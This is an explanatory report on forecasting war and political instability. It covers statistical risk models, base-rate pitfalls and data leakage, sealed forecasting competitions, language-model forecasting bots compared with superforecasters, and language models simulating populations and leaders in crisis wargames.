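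Before an outbreak, the record of deaths contains only zeros, just like thousands of other records from places where no outbreak followed. The model therefore has to rely on conditions that change slowly, or on things that are hard to measure. Jay Ulfelder, research director of the Political Instability Task Force from 2001 to 2010, named two things that are hard to measure in an interview with Korte, *5 Q's for Social Science Forecasting Expert Jay Ulfelder*. They were the behaviour of armed groups and the tenor of political discourse, and he said that better data on them would be very expensive. In *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* (2022), the ViEWS researchers Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre credit a decade of research with a tremendous improvement in predicting whether ongoing conflicts will continue, but still call useful conflict prediction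 "daunting".

Escalation in a continuing war is also more common than the onset of a new one. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tests language models on whether deaths over the next 14 days will exceed 130% of a two-week baseline. Its main test has 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and violence escalated in 21% of them. If the invented model above kept its 80% recall and 5% false-alarm rate on these cases, about 81% of its alarms would be right, compared with 14% for onsets. Always answering "no" would be right 79% of the time, compared with 99% for onsets.

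The researchers also tried the method, unchanged, on 300 cases from 12 other countries, including Poland and Belarus as well as Syria and Yemen. That is a harder and more useful check. But it still tests only predictions of a rise over two weeks, so a good score doesn't show a commander that the system would have foreseen the start of any of these wars. A test that mixes old and new wars has the same drawback, because a model can do well on the old ones and miss every new one. Developers can avoid this by reporting a separate score for places that had been peaceful.

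### The model that was "over 80%" accurate

The Task Force's best-known model shows how a true accuracy figure can mislead. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) reported that the model distinguished countries heading for instability from stable ones two years ahead with over 80% accuracy. Instability included civil wars and the fall of democracies.

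The model needed only four inputs: the type of regime, infant mortality, whether four or more neighbouring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. Regime type mattered most. Partial democracies split into uncompromising factions were most at risk, with odds of instability more than 30 times those of full autocracies, other things being equal.

Instability began in only 1.9% of the roughly 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003. The researchers therefore used the case-control method, which doctors use to study uncommon diseases. They matched each of 117 onsets with three stable countries from the same region and year. For an African country where instability began in 1969, for example, they randomly chose three African countries that were stable from 1965 to 1971, and compared all four using data from 1967. They then set the threshold for predicting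 instability so that the model made errors at about the same rate in both groups. It classified 80.3% of the onsets and 81.8% of the stable cases correctly.

This is a good way to find risk factors, but onsets of instability make up a quarter of the cases in such a sample, compared with about one in fifty in the world. The difference changes what a high score means. In the samples, instability followed in 87% of the country-years that the model ranked in the riskiest tenth. A reader could easily mistake that figure for the chance that a country in the top tenth will become unstable within two years.

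Goldstone and colleagues also tested the model by imagining an analyst who had it in 1994 and used it to rank all eligible countries by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004, without the data from later years. They counted countries in the riskiest fifth as alarms.

| 1995–2004 | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm (riskiest fifth) | 18 | 233 |
| No alarm | 3 | 992 |

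The model correctly predicted 18 of the 21 onsets, a recall of 86%. But only 18 of its 251 alarms were correct, a precision of about 7%. It classified 81% of all country-years correctly, while predicting no onset every time would have been right for 98%. The tenth of country-years it ranked riskiest contained 14 of the onsets, about one for every nine country-years, or 11% rather than 87%.

The model was still informative, since a country with an alarm was about 24 times as likely to become unstable as one without. The researchers also printed the counts, from which anyone can work out the 7%. But readers can be misled when the accuracy figure is quoted without those counts. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) described certain models to policy readers as having "a demonstrated accuracy of over 80 percent in early identification of political crises". Few people would guess from this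 that more than nine alarms in ten could be false.

The meaning of the 80% also varies. In his slides, Philip Schrodt of Parus Analytics reports "roughly 80% accuracy" for the Task Force's models and specifies that this is the AUC, or area under the curve. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen onset above a randomly chosen quiet case. It doesn't depend on how many quiet cases there are, so a model can have a high AUC and very low precision.

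The model was better at finding fragile countries than at predicting when their crises would begin. When Goldstone and colleagues used data from four years before an onset instead of two, accuracy fell only to 75%. Its forecasts are therefore more useful to an aid agency with a ten-year budget than to a minister deciding whether to travel next month.

The model's accuracy did not last. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) reassessed it and found that its predictive power had varied a good deal over time. It had peaked in 1995–2004, the years of the original test, and was relatively poor in the more recent period. The paper found that the Arab uprisings did not fully explain the decline, although they broke out in autocracies, which the model rates as fairly safe. Two other published models, one of nonviolent uprisings and one of armed conflict, had similar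 problems. Chenoweth had co-written the first of these, so the criticism did not come only from rivals.

Their explanation is that the causes of instability change. The design of the 2010 test may also have contributed. It simulated an analyst in 1994 who had no later data, but the researchers had chosen the model's four inputs using data up to 2003, so they already knew which ones worked in most of the test years. Four of the 21 onsets came to light only after they had built the model, and it still ranked three of those in the riskiest fifth. This is some evidence that hindsight did not inflate the model's accuracy, but four cases are too few to settle the matter. Either way, the model's accuracy in 1995–2004 was no guide to how well it would do a decade later.

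### When the answer leaks into the test

Researchers hoped that machine learning would improve on such simple models. In 2017 Bennett wrote that it was "already improving on the predictive power of logistic regression", a decades-old method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Bennett's reading list included a 2016 study in which Muchlinski and colleagues reported that random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, were much better at predicting civil wars.

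In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) re-examined the data and code from papers in which complex models beat logistic regression at predicting civil war. Every such paper they found had leakage, meaning that information about the outcome had reached the model during training or testing. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

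An earlier version of the paper, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describes the error in each of four studies. Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) then reused a dataset with values filled in this way. Kaufman and colleagues (2019) instead included inputs that were proxies for civil war.

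Nearly every study of poor or war-torn countries has to fill gaps in its data, and doing so can give a model part of the answer it is meant to predict. Suppose a country's income is missing for 1998, the year a war began there. A program fills the gap by copying from similar rows and treats "war began" as one of the similarities, so it inserts an income typical of countries where wars begin. When researchers later use the model to predict the 1998 war, one of its inputs is based partly on the fact that the war began.

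Proxies for the outcome are easier to recognise. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for it. A model that predicts war can likewise score almost perfectly on past data if its inputs include a consequence of the war, but that input will not be available before the next war.

The civil-war papers all appeared in leading political science journals, but readers could not have found any of these errors without the code and data. An adviser who cites a peer-reviewed accuracy figure may be repeating a mistake that neither she nor the reviewers could see. Kapoor and Narayanan count 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields, and regard this as a minimum. They propose that researchers complete a 21-question form explaining why their results don't suffer from it.

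Their result concerns how much complex models improve on simpler ones, and it does not show that civil war is unpredictable. Goldstone and colleagues had similarly found that neural networks did not substantially improve on regression. Ulfelder expected the same for any rare event, because a few dozen examples do not give a complex method enough to learn from. Complex methods may do better at forecasting monthly deaths, where there are far more records.

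Leakage is also a serious problem in testing language models, which may have read about the outcome during training.

### Forecasts sealed in advance

The surest protection against leakage is to submit a forecast before anyone knows the outcome. The ViEWS team has organised two competitions that work this way. *United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier one, in which entrants forecast how violence involving states would change across Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. A scoring committee independent of the organisers and the entrants judged the results.

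*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change anywhere. Even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of violence in previously peaceful places. Complex models with large amounts of data were still the best individual tools for predicting changes in deaths, but they were hard to interpret.

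A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat because change is rare, just as always saying "no" is 99% accurate when an event happens 1% of the time. Neither is useful as a warning. The organisers concluded that the problem came partly from asking for a single number. A forecast of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60% chance of two deaths or a 1% chance of 120, and only the second should worry a foreign ministry.

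The organisers therefore asked entrants in the next competition for the whole range of possible outcomes and how likely each was. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries by the end of June 2024. They used data up to April to forecast monthly deaths in conflicts involving states from July 2024 to June 2025. Teams could cover every country in the world, squares about 55 kilometres wide in Africa and the Middle East, or both. Each forecast consisted of between 15 and 1,000 possible death tolls, so a team that saw a 1% risk of disaster could make one in every hundred of its tolls disastrously high. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, which describes one entry, reports that the organisers stored the forecasts securely until the outcomes were known.

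The teams also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October. The organisers wanted these because one year gives little data for comparing models, and scores vary a lot from year to year. But only the sealed forecasts rule out the influence of hindsight, because a team that builds a model in 2024 already knows what happened in 2022, even if the model's data end earlier.

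The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities. For every possible number of deaths x, it compares the forecast chance of x deaths or fewer with what happened:

score = the sum over x of (forecast chance of x deaths or fewer − o)²

Here o is 1 if the actual toll was x or lower and 0 if it was higher. As with the Brier score, lower is better. A good warning improves even this score very little, as an invented example shows. A country faces a 1% chance each month of an attack that kills 120 people, and otherwise has no deaths. One team forecasts exactly those odds, while another always forecasts zero deaths. Over 100 months with one attack, the first team's scores add up to 118.8 and the second's to 120, a difference of only 1% even though the first team assessed the danger perfectly.

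In the real data, 87% of country-months and 99% of the monthly records for squares had no deaths, so most of any average score comes from places and months without deaths. Two of the entries only reuse each country's past death tolls, so, according to their own descriptions, they could not predict an outbreak at all. Such a model may still get a respectable average score.

Hegre and colleagues published the rules and the entries before the forecasting year began, so nobody could adjust the test afterwards. They planned a full comparison for autumn 2025. PRIO announced a public dashboard that would score the forecasts each month as the death counts became available.

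Researchers in the field now regularly test their models against simple benchmarks. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) compares three models with five such benchmarks over six past years. One benchmark predicts zero deaths everywhere, and another centres its forecast on the last known count. A third, which the ViEWS team calls "conflictology", treats each square's death tolls from the past 12 months as 12 equally likely outcomes. A model that cannot beat conflictology adds nothing useful beyond recent history.

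Comparisons with ViEWS need care. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares a new model, ShapeFinder, with the ViEWS forecasts for four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023. It acknowledges that the ViEWS forecasts were made live and that the ViEWS model was tuned for horizons of up to 36 months. ShapeFinder used only data from before each period, but its developers were working after the events. Even if they were scrupulous, better accuracy in such a test is weaker evidence than better accuracy with forecasts sealed before the events.

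### When a poor alarm is worth having

Whether a model with 14% precision is worth using depends on what people do with its alarms. If an analyst spends a day reading about the country after each alarm, then with the first model in the invented example she would spend 58 days reading and find 8 of the 10 onsets. To find all 10 by reading about every country in every month, she would need 1,000 days.

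Her reading also raises the share of warnings that are correct. If she dismisses 40 of the 50 false alarms and, by mistake, one of the 8 true warnings, 7 of the 17 warnings she passes on are correct, or about 41%. To do this, she needs information that the model lacks, such as embassy reports. If she only rereads the same news, she will probably repeat the model's errors.

The Task Force model would have flagged about 25 countries a year, of which about two became unstable. An intelligence agency can watch 25 countries more closely, although it may well have been watching many of them already. Bennett adds that the false alarms are worth studying, since comparing them with the true ones may reveal signs that distinguish them.

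Ulfelder argued that even simple and moderately accurate models were often a big improvement on existing practice, because political scientists had avoided forecasting for so long. He thought small gains in forecasting wars and atrocities could lead to better policy.

His argument is persuasive for cheap and reversible steps, such as a closer look, a call to the embassy or an extra delivery of medical supplies to a regional warehouse. It is much weaker if the alarm itself triggers an evacuation, sanctions or a troop deployment, because most of those actions would respond to conflicts that were never going to start. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the harm each kind of error would do, which accuracy scores don't measure.

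## How language models compare with human forecasters

A risk model such as ViEWS forecasts only deaths in each coming month, whereas a language model can be used to forecast anything people can put into a question, such as whether a particular minister will resign by June. Several forecasting systems built on language models now compete with the best human forecasters, so it helps to know first how good those forecasters are.

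### The human standard

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Many of the forecasts were about whether something, such as a country's growth rate, would rise, fall or stay about the same. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analysed more than 80,000 of their probability estimates. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

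The IARPA tournaments showed that some people forecast much better than others. After the first year, the Good Judgment Project put roughly the most accurate 2% of its volunteers in teams. These superforecasters stayed ahead in later years, which would be unlikely if they had just been lucky. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could tell 300 days in advance which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days in advance.

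Superforecasters do not always beat specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Mellers is a scientific adviser, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

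The people who advise ministers seldom have their forecasts scored. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at separating what would happen from what would not, and senior analysts were better at it than junior ones. Their main fault was underconfidence, as they hedged more than their record justified, especially on the questions that mattered most to policy. This is a much better result than Tetlock's, but the comparison is loose because Tetlock set his experts' questions, while intelligence analysts have some choice over what they predict.

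### From a question to a probability

The foreign minister in the invented example could ask a language-model forecaster whether mass protests will break out in a neighbouring capital within 30 days. Developers usually build such a forecaster by writing a program, known as a scaffold, around a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the scaffold uses prompts and tools to take the model through a long research process.

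The model first splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether anyone has called a march, whether the government is about to raise fuel prices and how the police treated the last crowd. It turns each of these into search queries, collects articles and discards those that are old or irrelevant. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, reports that Preseen's system even read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board.

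Language models forecast much more accurately when they can search for information. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave four Claude models only questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. On questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards, the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.183 to 0.192, only slightly better than the score of about 0.216 for a base-rate forecast. Three of the four had training cutoffs later than 30 June, so some of the answers may have been in their training data. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, mentions a live test in which removing search made a system's Brier score 3.6 times worse.

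The next step is to find the base rate, which here is 6 months in 120, or 5%. The model then reasons towards a number. In the standard prompt for its own automated forecasting bots, Metaculus instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

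The scaffold repeats this process several times, often with models from different companies. Suppose five runs give 12%, 15%, 18%, 20% and 35%. The median is 18%, and the outlying 35% has little effect on it. The range is an unreliable measure of the real uncertainty because all five runs may have used the same articles. In some systems, another model also compares the reasoning behind the forecasts before producing a final figure.

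Finally, developers may correct the figure using the system's record. A common method, Platt scaling, adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p′ ÷ (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the original probability, p′ is the corrected one, and developers choose a and b to fit past forecasts. If those forecasts were too close to 50%, a is greater than 1 and moves new forecasts further from 50%. With a = 1.3 and b = 0, the 18% becomes 12%. In Metaculus's tests, a correction of this kind improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

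*AI forecasting in 2026* also reports a survey of 39 bots in an autumn 2025 tournament. Of the prize-winners, 86% combined several forecasts, and winners called a model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the other bots. The survey can't show that these habits caused the wins, but the five best scaffolded bots all beat the same model without a scaffold, by about as much as models improve in nine months.

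Developers told Metaculus that forecasting bots sometimes mistook an open question for one already settled and submitted a near-certain forecast. A minister who received only the final percentage could not tell that this had happened.

### Level with superforecasters, two years on

The best-known claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters rests on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions are about future events, so no model can have read the answers. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and ACLED's records of political violence and protest. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

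In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that it could no longer statistically distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

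A high p-value means that the test did not detect a difference, which can happen even when one exists if there is too little data. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculated that it takes about 350 settled questions to reliably detect a forecaster's 0.02 Brier-score advantage over the market. In ForecastBench, 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024, according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data. By August 2026, only 57 of their market questions had an outcome.

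The AI systems have since answered newer questions, so the institute has to estimate statistically how the human participants would have done on them. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a commercial reason to object. But its point about teams is sound, because teams did better than individuals in randomised trials in the IARPA tournament.

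A problem that matters more to governments is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price for each market question, and a price of 36 cents on a one-dollar bet is already a forecast of about 36%. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who copied the price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's scale, where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The institute's own simple test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse than if they had copied it.

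Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so both seem to have improved on the market price. But 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. A foreign ministry with a question about a secret negotiation will usually have no market price to start from, so ForecastBench's market scores are a doubtful guide to how well a system would do there.

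### An open cup and a controlled match

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The Hindustan Times reported that Jeffrey Liang of Texas had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, which beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

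Metaculus also runs a controlled comparison called FutureEval. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters whom Metaculus had chosen for their records answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It selected the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared 99 could not affect the selection. It then combined the forecasts within each group of ten, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

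For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability the bots gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, lists six seasons. The last column shows what each average score means in a typical case where the professionals gave the outcome 60%.

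| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability where professionals said 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The professionals' lead in summer was tiny and far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the data are consistent with a real lead of several points for either team.

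The change since 2025 is too large to dismiss in this way, and it came sooner than expected. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would outperform professional forecasters by mid-2027, but it based this projection on models given a standard prompt, not on the best bots.

A cup win is consistent with a narrow defeat in the controlled match because the two contests measure different things. Anyone may enter the cup, and most entrants are not professionals. Its scoring also rewards staying closest to the truth for longest, which favours entrants who answer every question and update their forecasts constantly. Bots can do this easily, while people get busy or bored. In the spring 2026 cup, one of Metaculus's own bots finished 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower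 half of that group.

Luck also matters more in a forecasting cup, because with hundreds of entrants the winner is usually both skilled and lucky that season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* likens such wins to exhibition results, even though its author works with one of the companies that compete in these cups.

Betting profits are weaker evidence still because, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out, they also depend on timing, bet size and appetite for risk. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But in a trial that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite, six leading language models traded with real money for 57 days and each lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi.

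Combining forecasts also changes the ranking. In spring, the two teams finished close together, even though nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. By summer, only four did. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08, far behind the team of ten, so including more bots did not produce better forecasts.

A government buying forecasts gets a particular system and should ask for that system's own record, because the average of the ten best bots may not reflect how it performs. Mantic, the London start-up that has worked for the British government, came fourth among the bots in the spring tournament. When Metaculus ranked bots and professionals together on the 99 shared questions, Mantic's bot came 19th, behind all ten professionals. One season is too short to establish its true rank.

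### What carries over to national security

Some government questions closely resemble the test questions. The 30-day protest question has a clear deadline, press coverage and a usable base rate, so a system that does well on Metaculus may well answer it accurately. Using such a system would also be cheap. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

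Few test questions concern war or diplomacy. Typical FutureEval questions are how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI will file to sell shares. Of the roughly 1,500 later questions that Li and colleagues used, 34 were about geopolitics. On those 34, one Claude Opus model had a Brier score of 0.102 and a newer one had 0.229 (lower is better). A sample that small is weak evidence about which model a foreign ministry should use.

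Test questions also come with rules for deciding the answer. An agency can write such rules for its own questions, but a question that is easy to settle may not be the one the minister cares about. For example, an agency can easily check whether two presidents met before June, but the minister may want to know whether they trust each other, which is harder to check.

Leaders often ask conditional questions, such as how a neighbour would react if they expelled its ambassador, and companies already sell AI forecasts that answer them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer models have probably improved, but the institute's staff would not guess by how much.

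Longer horizons are also largely untested. Forecasts in the Metaculus Cup reach about four months ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

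Secret information could help either language models or human forecasters. Both teams in FutureEval relied on public material, and no published comparison has given language models and intelligence analysts the same classified files. According to Bennett, the best superforecasters beat analysts who had access to such files, which suggests that public news is enough for many questions. It is unlikely to be enough when a few people make a decision, tell nobody and leave little evidence.

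An average score is an even poorer guide to how well forecasters predict rare shocks. Metaculus's prompt favours the status quo, which is usually good advice but is bad advice just before an invasion. Suppose one of the 99 shared questions asks about a surprise attack, the professionals give it a 10% chance and the bots 1%, and the attack happens. That question alone would lower the bots' average by 2.3 points, about nine times the summer gap. A single shock could therefore decide which team looks better, and results from a season without one provide very little evidence of which team would have predicted it.

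A supplier may try to fill this gap by showing how well its system would have predicted past coups and invasions. In such tests the answer can leak to the model, and telling it to forget what it has read about a coup does not help. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models told to pretend they did not know the outcome had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that really did not know it. Search engines can also leak the answer by returning an article with the wrong date. Several early claims that AI had matched superforecasters came from tests of this kind. Developers learn a great deal from replaying past questions, but only if they use a model whose training ended before the event and a sealed archive of earlier news. A government can instead ask the supplier for forecasts sealed before the events take place, as the ViEWS organisers did.

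### Brenner's case against the oracle

Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the US National Security Agency who is now at MIT, makes the most direct argument against relying on these systems for strategic warning. In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), he says governments should adopt AI quickly, but calls it a dangerous illusion that AI alone could beat human judgment in strategic decisions.

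His practical objection is that AI systems often lack the data they need on closed countries such as North Korea, and that adversaries plant false information. He also argues that training on the past is dangerous, and gives the Cuban missile crisis as an example. The United States did not fly U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviets had not put offensive missiles there, because the Soviets had never done such a thing before.

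The 2026 results don't weaken his point about missing data, since nobody ran those tests on hard targets. His Cuban example is less convincing as a case against machines, because human analysts made that mistake. Today's forecasting systems also use current news, so they don't depend only on old training data. But like those analysts, they tend to start from what has usually happened. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how this tendency has recently led both human and AI forecasters to underestimate the speed of AI progress year after year.

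An uncertain political event can still have a useful probability. The Canadian analysts and the superforecasters show that people can give such probabilities and be right about as often as they claim. Brenner's deeper objection is that the future AI is trying to forecast is not fixed and so cannot be quantified in probabilities. The same situation can lead to several outcomes, and governments react to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain. His argument rules out predicting events with certainty, which none of the leading forecasters in these tests claims to do, but it does not rule out useful probabilities. Brenner himself accepts that warnings will improve and will remain probabilistic.

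His point about closed minds is stronger. Israel's military intelligence chief was certain in 1973 that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game involving an attack on Pearl Harbor because they found it too improbable. A forecasting system can help a little here, since a prompt like Metaculus's makes the model describe how the unlikely outcome could happen, but leaders may still not read the description.

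Brenner also warns that if competing AI systems within a government ever agreed, surprise would become more likely. Li and colleagues provide some support for this. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.42 on questions settled before 2025, many of which could have been covered in the Claude models' training data. It was 0.62 on later questions, because the Claude models tended to give the same hedged answers. If an agency asks five models for the probability of an invasion and all five give 3%, their agreement is much weaker confirmation than agreement among five independent analysts.

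## Language models as stand-ins for populations and governments

The systems that compete with superforecasters estimate how likely an event is. Language models can also simulate the people whose actions would cause it. The foreign minister who is worried about protests could have an analyst ask 1,000 simulated residents of the neighbouring capital whether they would join a march over fuel prices. The analyst could also prompt a model to respond as that country's president to the expulsion of his ambassador.

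Counts from these simulations describe the model's answers, but they are easily mistaken for forecasts. If 300 of the 1,000 simulated residents would march, the chance of a mass protest could still be well above or below 30%, because it also depends on whether anyone calls a march, whether the police close the roads, and what people do when they see their neighbours go or stay at home. If the simulated president retaliates in 7 runs out of 10, that shows how much the model's answers vary on one prompt. An analyst could turn such counts into probabilities only with a record of many earlier simulations and of what the real people then did.

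### Putting a model in role

The simplest method is to describe a person in the prompt, say a 34-year-old teacher in Asunción with two children, and tell the model to answer as she would. Developers can add material about a real person, such as answers to earlier survey questions or a long interview transcript. For a leader, they can use speeches, a biography and past decisions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models play the invented leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The file on "Premier Beta" describes a cunning party veteran with a high tolerance for risk. It also states that he has 347 warheads and sets out his military doctrine and his intelligence service's view of the other side.

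The model then answers an open question or picks from a list of actions. Experiments on governments usually use a list, because researchers can count the choices over thousands of runs.

To simulate a group, a program calls the model separately for each member and passes information between them. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town of 25 such members, called agents. The researchers asked each agent which of the others it knew, and the share of pairs who knew each other rose from 17% to 74% over two simulated days. Later simulations are much larger. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how Canadian adults would judge their government's AI strategy, cites a simulation of a universal basic income with more than 10,000 agents.

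Rivera and colleagues (2024) simulated eight countries in a similar way. On each of 14 simulated days, every country's agent chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. A language model then wrote up the consequences, and the agents read them before choosing again. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe and reuse this design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*.

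Ten thousand agents that run on one model all share its errors. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that agents may also drift towards uniform behaviour in long runs, and that a simulation of a real event may repeat what the model has read about it. A re-enactment of a past uprising can therefore look accurate because the model's training data included accounts of that uprising.

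### Simulated survey respondents

Park and colleagues ran the best-known test of simulated respondents, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 people, built an agent from each interview, and had the agents answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. According to the summary in *Conditional Endorsement*, the agents reproduced the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

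The 85% figure is the agents' accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. If participants repeated 80% of their answers (an invented figure), the agents matched 85% of 80%, or 68%. The adjustment is reasonable, since nobody can expect an agent to predict an answer that the person herself would change. But an adviser who tells a minister that simulated citizens are "85% accurate" will probably mislead her into thinking that 85% of their answers were right.

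The method also needed an interview with every person it simulated. A foreign ministry wants simulated respondents most where it can't send interviewers, and there it may know little more than people's ages, jobs and regions. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) builds some simulated respondents from demographic details alone and others from survey answers, then compares both with real respondents' attitudes to retirement. This design could show how much the missing information matters. A ministry could run the same comparison in any country for which it has one trustworthy poll.

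A model's success on an American questionnaire is weak evidence that it can simulate Egyptians or Iranians, and the choice of language may also affect its answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) cites work by Naous and colleagues, who found that models made different value judgments when prompted in Arabic than in English. An analyst simulating residents of Cairo has to choose between the two languages, and Arabic isn't necessarily better, because people in many other countries wrote much of the Arabic text that models learn from.

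Even a perfect simulation of a survey would tell the minister only what people think, not who will join a march.

### Simulated leaders and 107 experts

The CIA's chatbot applies the same idea to individual presidents and prime ministers. The agency spent two years developing it, according to the New York Times report in The Star, which does not describe the material the chatbot's answers are based on. A chatbot built mainly on a leader's speeches would tend to repeat what the leader wants audiences to hear, so it would be a poor guide to a leader who bluffs.

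Researchers outside government have compared models with people who advise leaders. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 107 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds to play American officials, in 21 teams, during a fictional crisis near Taiwan in 2026. First, each team decided how a US carrier group should deal with a swarm of Chinese militia boats, and whether to let a new AI weapon fire automatically. Then the weapon misfired and killed Chinese crew members, and the teams planned a response. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate teams in the same game, giving the simulated players backgrounds drawn from the human sample.

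Overall the models' choices resembled the experts'. Both humans and models reacted to whether China was trying to escalate. There was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 13 of the 21 possible actions. For GPT-4, the same was true of 8 actions. However, with only 21 human teams, a statistical test can miss quite large differences.

The disagreements were over actions that matter in a crisis. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels in about 23 more games per hundred than GPT-4 did. The researchers also ran games without the president's three priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 opened fire in 17 more games per hundred when the briefing included these priorities.

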